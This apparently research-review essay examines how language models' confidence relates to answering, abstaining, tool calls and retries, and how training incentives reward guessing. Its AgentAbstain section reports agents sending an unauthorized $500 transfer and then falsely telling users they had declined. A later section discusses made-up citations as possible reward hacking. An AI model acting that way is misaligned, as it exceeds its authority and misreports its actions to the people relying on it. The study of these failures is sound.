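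Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's output correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of the training, though some of this gain may come from using a probe instead of asking for a number. But on science and medical questions, confidence was more closely related to consistency than to accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When the model consistently chose the same wrong answer, its trained confidence was often far too high.

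On arithmetic, by contrast, confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84. The arithmetic test questions came from a separate category but closely resembled the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again. Across individual questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as similarity to the training data fell.

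Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, because it draws on a property of the model's own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, in which the model learns how well it does on particular topics. An outside observer could learn the same thing from a record of the model's right and wrong answers. Confidence that tracks accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than confidence that tracks consistency, even though it is more accurate.

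When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy, so it was not just copying the final answer probabilities. The result favors a first-order signal that training can make available, at least in small models answering without reasoning. It also suggests that self-monitoring is limited, because a false belief may produce the same internal signal as a true one that the model holds equally firmly.

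Consistency can't fully explain abstention, though. When Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the entropy of the answer probabilities, Gemma 3's hidden states still predicted abstention.

### When "confidence drives abstention" becomes circular

If verbal confidence is a report of readiness to answer, the claim that it drives abstention is partly circular, because it would mean that models answer when they are disposed to answer. The claim would still have some content because the disposition exists before anyone offers the model a choice, and changing the disposition changes the decision. But it would no longer show that the model abstains because it judges that it may be wrong.

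A model could assign every answer a fixed but arbitrary level of readiness to answer, report that level as its confidence, and abstain when it is low. Its stated confidence would predict almost perfectly whether it answered, and steering the internal state behind that confidence would change how often it abstained. But the answers it gave would be no more accurate than if it had skipped questions at random.

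Token-probability confidence is less open to this objection. Across the models and question sets that Kumaran tested, it predicted abstention better where it also predicted correctness better, which is what we would expect if models abstain because their evidence is weak. The steering result for the part specific to token probabilities adds causal support in Gemma 4. But the steering vector came from differences in token probabilities among correct answers only, so it may represent how firmly the model holds an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be true.

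## Tools, help and extra effort in agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a calculator, a search engine or an email account. It has more options than a model taking a quiz, because it can act, look something up, try again, ask the user what they meant, or stop. Its mistakes can also do more harm, for instance if it cancels a flight before checking that another is available.

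The choice to use a tool should still depend on confidence. Suppose a model is right with probability p on its own and with probability q when it uses a tool, and a call costs c, as a fraction of what a right answer is worth. Calling the tool pays on average when

p < q - c.

If the tool is always right and each call deducts a tenth of the score for a right answer, the model should call it whenever its confidence is below 0.9. Without that deduction, the model loses nothing by calling the tool every time. Whether a call is wasteful therefore depends on the size of the deduction as well as on what the model can do alone.

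### Needing a tool and calling one

Earlier studies relied on human annotators or another model to decide which questions require a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) based the decision on each model's own ability. Each model tried every problem ten times without tools, and a problem counted as needing a tool if the model failed at least once. The researchers then offered the model a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether it called the tool. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic expressions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability.

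Need and action did not match on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The other figures in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Model and task | Called when it needed the tool | Called when it didn't | Mismatch | Mismatch if it never called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, arithmetic | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
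| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, facts | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, facts | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, facts | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

In seven of the eight cases, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, so its decisions did track need to some degree. But never calling the tool would have given a lower mismatch rate, also in seven of the eight. This is partly a fault of the measure, which counts a needless calculator call as just as bad as a missed one. Cheng and colleagues describe no penalty for a call, so it was sensible for a model to use the calculator whenever it was slightly unsure. Most of Qwen3 8B's mismatch on arithmetic came from needless calls, which it made on 38.2% of the problems,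 while it missed needed calls on only 3.5%.

Missed calls are harder to justify. Llama 3.2 3B didn't use the calculator on 39.0% of the arithmetic problems even though it couldn't solve them reliably. But the definition of need is strict, because a problem counts as needing a tool if the model fails it even once in ten tries. A model that is right 93% of the time has about an even chance of failing at least once, and it would be right not to call the tool if calls took a lot of time or money. Raising the number of tries from 5 to 15 increased the average share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a tool from 26.2% to 34.7%.

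### Did the models know they needed help?

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from the hidden states whether a model needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect prediction. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 in many middle and late layers of most models. On factual questions, it did so in far fewer layers.

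Surface cues could explain this difference. The arithmetic problems ranged from sums like 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers, so a probe could do well just by detecting long expressions. The difficulty of a factual question is much harder to judge from its wording.

The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal in the late layers at the last token, just before the model chose its next word. The same was true in Llama 3.1 70B, where the cosine similarity at the last layer was -0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for facts. The researchers present this as the reason that models fail to act on their need for a tool. But near-orthogonality is weak evidence here, as it was for Kumaran's probes, because need and action were only weakly related to begin with. Their correlation, calculated separately from the published counts, was between -0.07 and 0.23. Probes trained on two nearly unrelated labels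 tend to find nearly unrelated directions, so the angle mostly reflects the mismatch in behavior.

To find out where the errors arose, the researchers treated the need probe's output as the model's own belief. In the two models they traced, the probe was usually right when the action was wrong, so they concluded that most errors occur when the model fails to act on its belief. But the probe had learned from the correct labels, so it could be right about need more often than the model's actions were, even if the model never formed a belief about needing a tool.

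Cheng and colleagues added the action direction to the hidden states, or subtracted it, and corrected between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions. They did not steer along the need direction, on the grounds that no output faithfully reveals a model's belief. But if the model uses its need signal, changing that signal should change whether it calls the tool, which is easy to observe. Without this experiment, the results can't distinguish a model that computes whether it needs a tool but doesn't use the result from one that never computes it.

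In an appendix, the researchers asked each model whether it needed a tool before letting it solve the problem. On arithmetic, the answers correlated only weakly with actual need (0.07 to 0.23). Llama 3.1 8B said it needed no tool for any of the factual questions. But the models then mostly acted on their answers, contradicting them on only 2% to 20% of the arithmetic problems. By this measure, their monitoring was poor and their control was fairly good, the reverse of what the probes seemed to show. Asking also changed 18% to 49% of the decisions about whether to call a tool, much as asking people to judge their learning changes what they choose to restudy.

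Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained similar probes on two larger models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using multi-step tasks. They took their labels from the correct next action listed in a dataset, so their probe predicts whether the task requires a tool, not whether the model itself would fail without one. They also deleted features, but only from the probe's input. As they point out, this tests what the probe relies on, not what causes the model to call a tool.

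### Acting on the probe from outside

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used a probe to change what the model did. They built 18 simulated environments with easy, medium and hard tasks, and tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A model counted as needing a tool for a task if it failed the task without one. After training on 900 tasks, the probe predicted this need on 2,250 new ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

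The models called tools too often by default. The smallest made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, the models made fewer calls but also skipped many useful ones. Qwen3 4B lost more than twice as much accuracy per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones.

Sun and colleagues instead ran the probe on each task and started the model's response with a sentence that matched the result. If the probe predicted that the model didn't need a tool, they used "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, they used a sentence saying that the model needed one. The model then wrote the rest of the response. Averaged over the six models, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

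The models differ widely around this average. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 83.1% to 88.3%. The accuracy of the two smallest Qwen models changed by less than a point.

The difficulty of many of these tasks was also obvious. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might involve numbers in the trillions or a made-up country. The probe still worked within each level of difficulty, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96, so it was doing more than telling easy tasks from hard ones. But each level contained 15 kinds of task, and the probe may have learned which kinds the model tends to fail.

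Sun and colleagues tested one version of this objection by training a second probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. On Qwen3 4B, at a setting where the two probes led to similar numbers of calls, the original probe gave 84.8% accuracy and the difficulty probe 82.2%. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues. On six ordinary question-answering sets, where difficulty is less obvious, even probes trained and tested on the same set had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.84.

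On three of those sets, the probe roughly halved the number of searches while slightly raising accuracy. But telling the model that it must use tools cut searches by about as much. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, Qwen3 4B made 802 searches by default, 404 with the probe and 367 with this instruction. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher with the probe than with the instruction, or 7 questions out of 250. Most of the reduction in searches therefore doesn't depend on information about what the model knows.

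Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the probe with a direct question. They asked Qwen3 4B whether it could solve the task without tools, and used the probability it gave to "No" to choose the opening sentence. Accuracy was 87.1% with this method and 90.4% with the probe, at about 0.76 tool calls per task in both cases. The probe worked better, but the model's output already contained some of the useful information.

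Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and its tool use differed greatly between them. It used the calculator on 19% of the problems in Cheng and colleagues' study, but averaged 1.6 tool calls per task in Sun and colleagues' environments. The tasks, tools and prompts all differed, so neither figure describes a fixed tendency of the model.

### Deciding how hard to try

An agent can also respond to doubt by thinking for longer or starting again. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 before and after solving each of 100 problems. They call the second rating a judgment of learning, although it measures confidence in an answer already given. The second rating distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.60 in all nine models, and 0.87 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

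Confidence had no consistent relationship with how much the models wrote while reasoning. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were more confident, while several open models wrote more. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models monitor themselves but don't use the result to regulate their effort.

Reasoning length is a questionable measure of control, though, because a good controller would also give up on hopeless problems. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, and the model can recognize a right answer once it has one. A second attempt then raises its chance of success by

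1 - (1 - p)² - p = p(1 - p).

The gain is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. A model that divided its effort optimally might therefore spend the same small amount on its most and least promising problems, so comparing its effort at high and low confidence would show no difference.

Writing more when confident can also make sense if the extra effort is more likely to succeed, just as people search their memory longer when they have a strong feeling of knowing. Some problems take many steps however sure the model is. When the rating comes after the reasoning, the length of the reasoning may have influenced the confidence, as effort influenced the confidence of Koriat's students. A fairer test would measure how much extra reasoning improves the answer to each problem, and check whether the model reasons more on the problems where it helps most.

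Cao and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to both ratings on the 100 problems, whose answers they knew. They used it after each attempt at a new problem to decide whether to accept the answer or make the model try again. Each retry began with the earlier answers, their ratings and the reasons for those ratings, but not the earlier reasoning. If there were several attempts, a separate run of the model chose the best one without seeing the ratings.

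On 1,859 problems, this controller raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 48.3% to 56.9%. The score rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam, from 74.3% to 84.3% on programming, and from 36.1% to 41.1% on problems with images. The model made 2.4 attempts per problem on average, and the cost per problem rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Four independent attempts, combined in a final step, cost $1.42 per problem and reached 53.7%.

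It isn't clear how much of the gain came from using confidence. In a smaller test on 100 problems, a single attempt scored 44.0%, the full controller 47.0%, and the same number of retries assigned at random 45.7%. The margin of error was about ten points either way, so this test can't show whether the ratings improved final accuracy. They did help the controller decide when to stop. When it accepted a first answer, that answer was right 77% of the time, compared with 43% when stopping was random.

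Most of the benefit came on problems where the model had given its first answer a low rating. The controller gave these problems nearly the maximum number of attempts, and accuracy on them rose from 16% to 42%. On the problems with the highest ratings, accuracy fell from 67% to 64%. Low confidence in Sonnet 4.6 was therefore usually a good reason to try again, since it seldom meant that the problem was hopeless.

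A rule outside Sonnet 4.6 made better use of its ratings than the model did, as with GPT-5-nano in the penalty experiment. But Sonnet 4.6 couldn't make a fresh attempt in the ordinary test, so its lower score there doesn't show that it failed to act on low confidence. It was also the only one of the nine models that passed all of Cao and colleagues' checks on ranking and calibration, and they tested the controller with no other model.

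### Knowing when not to act

Extra effort doesn't help when the task has a problem, such as contradictory instructions or a broken tool. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such problems and hold back. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair was sound, and the other differed only by one change that gave the agent a reason not to go ahead. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document. In the altered task, the official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

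An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the sound version and either declines the flawed one or asks about it. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. An overall abstention rate would be ambiguous because it doesn't distinguish abstaining on flawed tasks from abstaining on sound ones.

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 scored below 50%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have declined. They did best when they lacked a tool they needed (67% of pairs) and worst when they found conflicting evidence (28%). A model that completed the sound version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the altered one.

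In some tasks, agents could discover the problem only while working. In 74% of failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the tool result that revealed the problem. This could be a monitoring-control gap, where agents notice a problem but don't act on it, or the agents may not have recognized what the result meant. Liu and colleagues did not measure the agents' confidence, so the benchmark can't separate these explanations.

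In some transcripts, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification step was missing and still sent an unauthorized $500 transfer, so noticing the problem was not enough to stop them. In 2.6% of all runs on the altered tasks, the agent took the action it should have withheld and then told the user that it had declined.

Liu and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent took no harmful action but did not explain that there was a problem. This strict rule applied to 17.8% of the runs on altered tasks. They ran each task only once per model, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

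### Asking the user

AgentAbstain counts a request for clarification as a correct response, so its scores don't show how often agents asked instead of refusing. Asking is the natural response when a detail is missing or an instruction is ambiguous. In a separate average of the published scores, the models correctly handled 51% of the pairs with a missing detail and 39% of those with an ambiguous instruction.

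An agent's doubt about what the user wants is different from doubt about its own ability. An agent may be certain that it can book a flight but have too little information to tell which flight the user wants. A signal that predicts wrong answers on a quiz may therefore be useless for deciding when to ask the user for clarification.

Suppose an agent's reading of a request is right with probability r. Acting on the right reading is worth 1 and acting on the wrong one costs L. Asking costs a, mostly in delay and annoyance, but ensures that the agent then does the right thing. Acting without asking pays when

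r - (1 - r)L > 1 - a,

which is the same as

r > 1 - a / (1 + L).

Suppose success is worth 1 point and asking first loses 0.1 points. If a mistake only forfeits the point for success, the agent should act without asking when it is more than 90% sure. If a mistake also loses 9 points, it should be more than 99% sure. Mistakes are worse when an action is hard to reverse, so agents should stop or ask more readily before such actions. Liu and colleagues found little sign of this. Agents correctly declined 58.5% of the altered tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, and 61.8% of those that asked only for information.

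Other researchers have studied requests for help more directly. Liu and colleagues describe the Noisy-ToolBench experiment, in which agents given incomplete instructions invented the missing details instead of asking for them. They also cite two benchmarks from 2026. HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask a person for help when instructions are incomplete, and AskBench also trains models to decide when to ask.

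Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, whose work Liu and colleagues also discuss, suggest that a checkpoint, rather than the model, should decide whether an agent can act. It would block an action if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified, or the agent lacks authority. The agent would then have to ask for clarification, carry out a limited check, or hand the task to a person. Like Cao and colleagues' controller, this could make an agent safer without changing how the model itself uses its uncertainty.

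### Forecasts based on empty evidence

Sometimes neither a tool nor the user can supply the answer. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a stock would close higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could reliably know. They gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 54.0% of the time when the prompt also included a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

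Aggarwal then tested whether the figures in the panel had to be real. On a separate set of 24 market events, models gave a forecast 37.6% of the time with a genuine panel and 36.8% when every figure came from another date. With a shorter panel, the rate was 24.5%. Aggarwal concludes that the models respond to how authoritative the evidence looks rather than to the information in it.

The comparison between real and invented figures doesn't show this by itself, because the invented panels were consistent and plausible. The models had no way to detect them, and even a careful forecaster would have treated both kinds alike. The stronger evidence is that the models were more willing to forecast when given a panel, real or invented, although real indicators are almost useless for predicting a stock's direction over ten days. The models did take some account of the panel's contents, since they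 gave a forecast only 3.5% of the time when it belonged to a different company.

The 54.0% figure also makes the models seem more reckless than they were, because it counts every forecast, including those close to 50%, which are reasonable for a coin toss. Only 7.5% of responses were forecasts at least 15 points away from 50%. The average distance from 50% rose from 4.7 points without a panel to 7.7 points with one. The panel therefore had a large effect on whether the models gave a forecast, but little effect on how confident those forecasts were.

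The forecasts were still slightly worse than answering 50% every time, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250. The models could also tell when a panel did contain the answer. On questions such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, they almost always answered, and they were right 99.9% of the time.

In the experiment with invented figures, three models, all versions of Claude, accounted for most of the effect. They gave a forecast 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with the full one, whether its figures were real or invented. Four other models never gave a forecast, although one mostly produced replies that Aggarwal's software couldn't read. Three more nearly always gave one, whatever the panel.

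A short instruction removed most of the problem. When Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether anyone could know the answer in advance, they classified 90% of the questions with a full panel as unknowable and gave forecasts for fewer than 1% of those. The overall forecast rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%.

By contrast, telling the models in Wang and colleagues' penalty experiment to use their stated confidence made almost no difference. This may be because a model that states 51% confidence still has to compare that number with a threshold before deciding what to do. A model that has just written "unknowable" only has to act consistently with it, since Aggarwal's prompt gave nearly the same reason for declining.

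## How training strengthens or weakens the link

Training changes the model itself, not just what it does in one conversation, as an instruction like Aggarwal's does. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they teach it to imitate good replies, favor replies that people prefer, or earn rewards for solving problems. If one of these steps makes a model answer regardless of its confidence but leaves the confidence signal intact, training causes part of the monitoring-control gap, and different training might close it.

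### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual way of scoring language models encourages them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The table compares the average scores on such a test with those on a test that deducts three points for a wrong answer.

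| Chance of being right | Answer, no penalty | Answer, mistakes cost 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | -2.96 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | -1.80 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | +0.60 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, answering scores higher than saying "I don't know" in every row. The model's confidence can still help it choose between possible answers, but it makes no difference to whether the model should answer. Training on such a reward could therefore preserve a good confidence signal while teaching the model to ignore it when deciding whether to answer.

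Test scores also influence which data, designs and training methods developers choose. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model that answers only the 60 it is confident about gets 54 right, while the one that answers everything gets 66 right. A developer who looks only at accuracy will prefer the second model. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer mistakes because it often abstained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

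Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces some errors even if the training text contains none, so grading doesn't explain how errors first arise. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. If a model systematically gave too much probability to some group of texts, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the excess. Post-training doesn't necessarily do this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces a comparison in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterward. Post-training can therefore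 harm monitoring as well as control, although rescaling the probabilities can often restore calibration.

### Is grading the cause?

Training can make a language model more or less likely to say "I don't know", because that reply is a series of tokens like any other. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that incentives can change the style of a model's output but can't stop it from making things up, because the model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, however, points out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The objection would be stronger if models had no useful confidence signal, because rewards could then change how often they declined to answer but couldn't teach them which questions to decline.

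Grading may be only one of several causes of overconfident answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. If so, changing how public tests are scored would remove only part of the incentive to answer confidently.

Evidence that rewards cause guessing is also hard to obtain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to compare the same open models before and after post-training. The rate of made-up citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations in the prompt sharply raised the rate in post-trained models but not in the three pretrained models in the original analysis. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, scored the post-trained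 output higher 86% of the time.

This fits the idea that training rewards answers for looking well supported. But Naboulsi predicted before the experiment that the increase would be largest where making up a source was most tempting, and it wasn't. The post-trained models may only have been following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward caused the increase.

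### What reasoning training did to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. In one, the model must work out how much medicine to give a dog from a dose per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. The main score was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Pointing out the problem or asking for clarification counted as abstaining.

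Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. One was a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the other was s1.1, a version of a Qwen model. They also abstained less on maths and science questions, where reasoning training had improved s1.1's accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer generally raised its accuracy further, but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

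This result is weaker evidence about grading than it may seem, because both models learned to reason by imitating examples rather than earning rewards. A better test comes from Tülu 3, a Llama model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention improved in most categories as the model learned from good replies and then from preferences, but worsened on questions with missing information. Abstention then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check.

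Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the clear-cut reward caused the fall. The choice of problems may matter as much, because a model can't learn from maths problems with checkable answers that declining is sometimes right. Training one copy of the model with some unanswerable problems and another with a reward for abstaining would help separate the two explanations.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally represent a problem as unsolvable but don't report this. Both findings look like failures of control. But the developers of s1.1 trained it to write "Wait" and criticize itself at length, so some of the doubt it expresses may just be habit. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, the models also appeared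 to abstain more often on questions they should have answered.

A prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, with few additional needless refusals. The reasoning models had therefore kept some ability to decline the right questions. They may have needed the prompt to use that ability, or its descriptions may have helped them recognize the problems in the questions.

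Some later reasoning models abstain more readily. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declines many questions that o4-mini guesses at, and OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 makes things up much less often, especially when it reasons. But every SimpleQA question has an answer, so GPT-5-mini's result doesn't show that newer models have recovered the ability to notice a flawed question. In the 2026 AgentAbstain tests, agents still mishandled about 41% of the tasks they should have declined.

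### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its uncertainty accurately, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes in place of right-or-wrong rewards. A standard way to do this is to have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and to set

reward = c - (q - c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

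p - p(1 - q)² - (1 - p)q².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is correct, p. At p = 0.6, for example, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating a confidence of 1 earns 0.20. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model still earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

This reward trains monitoring but not control, because the model answers every time. The model might learn to report a confidence of 0.1 and still give the answer, even when a user could be better off without it. To prevent this, a developer would also have to reward abstaining or apply a confidence threshold outside the model.

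Yax and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case of training a model only to monitor itself. The weights they added left their models unable to answer questions, so the original model supplied the answers and the trained version supplied the confidence. The experiment could therefore test what a model can learn about its own accuracy, but not whether it would act on that knowledge.

### Rewarding abstention

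Developers can train a model directly to act on its confidence by giving it one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above t. Giving half a point for abstaining sets the same threshold as deducting a point for a wrong answer and giving nothing for abstaining.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for saying "I don't know" to ordinary right-or-wrong reinforcement learning. Across several models and datasets, a moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward also affected how the models traded accuracy against mistakes. First training the models on examples of abstaining sometimes helped them decline more of the questions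 they should have declined.

After training, a model may give fewer wrong answers without having learned to act on its confidence. Suppose it gets one point for a correct answer, half a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. It can correctly answer 40 of 50 geography questions and 10 of 50 chess questions, so it earns 50 points by answering everything. If it declines all the chess questions, it earns 40 + 25 = 65. If it declines only the questions it would get wrong, it earns 50 + 25 = 75. The model can therefore get 15 of the 25 extra points just by learning to recognize chess questions.

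### Telling a confidence rule from a topic rule

Testing the model on new topics can distinguish these policies, because a learned list of difficult subjects is no help there. Kadavath and colleagues' models did badly on some new tasks after training only on trivia. The confidence that Yax and colleagues trained into their models remained useful on new topics, but it largely followed how consistently the model chose an answer. In one of their models, confidence never fell below 25%, the chance level on a four-option question, even when the model kept choosing the same wrong option.

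The models' confidence began to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. It followed accuracy closely only on familiar kinds of question, so a developer who tests only on those could greatly overestimate how well the model will recognize its mistakes on other kinds.

Even on new topics, a model could succeed by using surface cues, such as rare names or long questions. A better test would be to teach the model the answers to some chess questions after its abstention training, without rewarding it for answering them. If the model acts on its confidence, it should start answering those questions and keep declining similar ones whose answers it hasn't learned. If it has learned to decline chess questions, it should keep declining all of them.

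Researchers could also change the penalty after training, or steer the model's confidence signal before and after training. If training has strengthened the link between confidence and abstention, the same change in the signal should affect the decision more after training.

It is still uncertain how general any such improvement would be. Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition in language models cites Steyvers and Peters, who argue that people and language models may differ in how much feedback and training improve their metacognition, and in whether the skill is general or tied to particular tasks.

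Some changes that look like learning may not require training. *I-CALM* (2026) gives a model incentives to abstain without changing the model. A training study should therefore compare its trained model with the original model under a prompt that states the same rewards. Otherwise, it may attribute to training an ability the original model already had.

### How often recent models answer wrongly

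Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The rates in the table are calculated from their published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point. The last two columns show the results when each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check |
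|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's rate of wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its rate of right answers by only 7. The consistency of its answers therefore helped identify which ones were wrong, but the model did not use that information by default. However, it would have had to answer twice to detect the disagreement, so the result doesn't show that it failed to use a signal it already had. The check also lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who judged it only by accuracy would reject it.

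With a one-point penalty for mistakes, all four models scored higher when the prompt mentioned the penalty, without any further training. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 per question. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. Like the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment, they were far too willing to answer when the penalty for mistakes was large.

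Hallucination rates vary widely among later models. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got 57% of the questions right on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, the highest score at the time. Of the 43% it didn't get right, it answered nearly 90% wrongly instead of declining, which is what the test calls the "hallucination rate". It was therefore wrong on nearly 40% of all questions and declined roughly 5%. The more recent Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of only 4% on an updated version of the test.

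A model can match that rate by declining most questions, without regard to what it knows. Suppose it could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but declines 90 of them at random. On average, it gets six of the remaining ten right and four wrong. Its rate is then 4 out of 94, or about 4%, the same as Gemini 4 Argon's. Its 6% accuracy would reveal the problem, but random declining would be harder to detect in a model that declined fewer questions.

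A better check is to estimate how the model would have done on the questions it declined. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about 33% of the SimpleQA questions by default. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, the share of all questions it got right rose from 37% to 46%. Assuming it then answered every question, it got about 27% of the declined ones right, compared with 55% of those it had answered by default. Its decisions to decline therefore tracked what it knew, though it may have relied partly on surface cues such as the question's topic.
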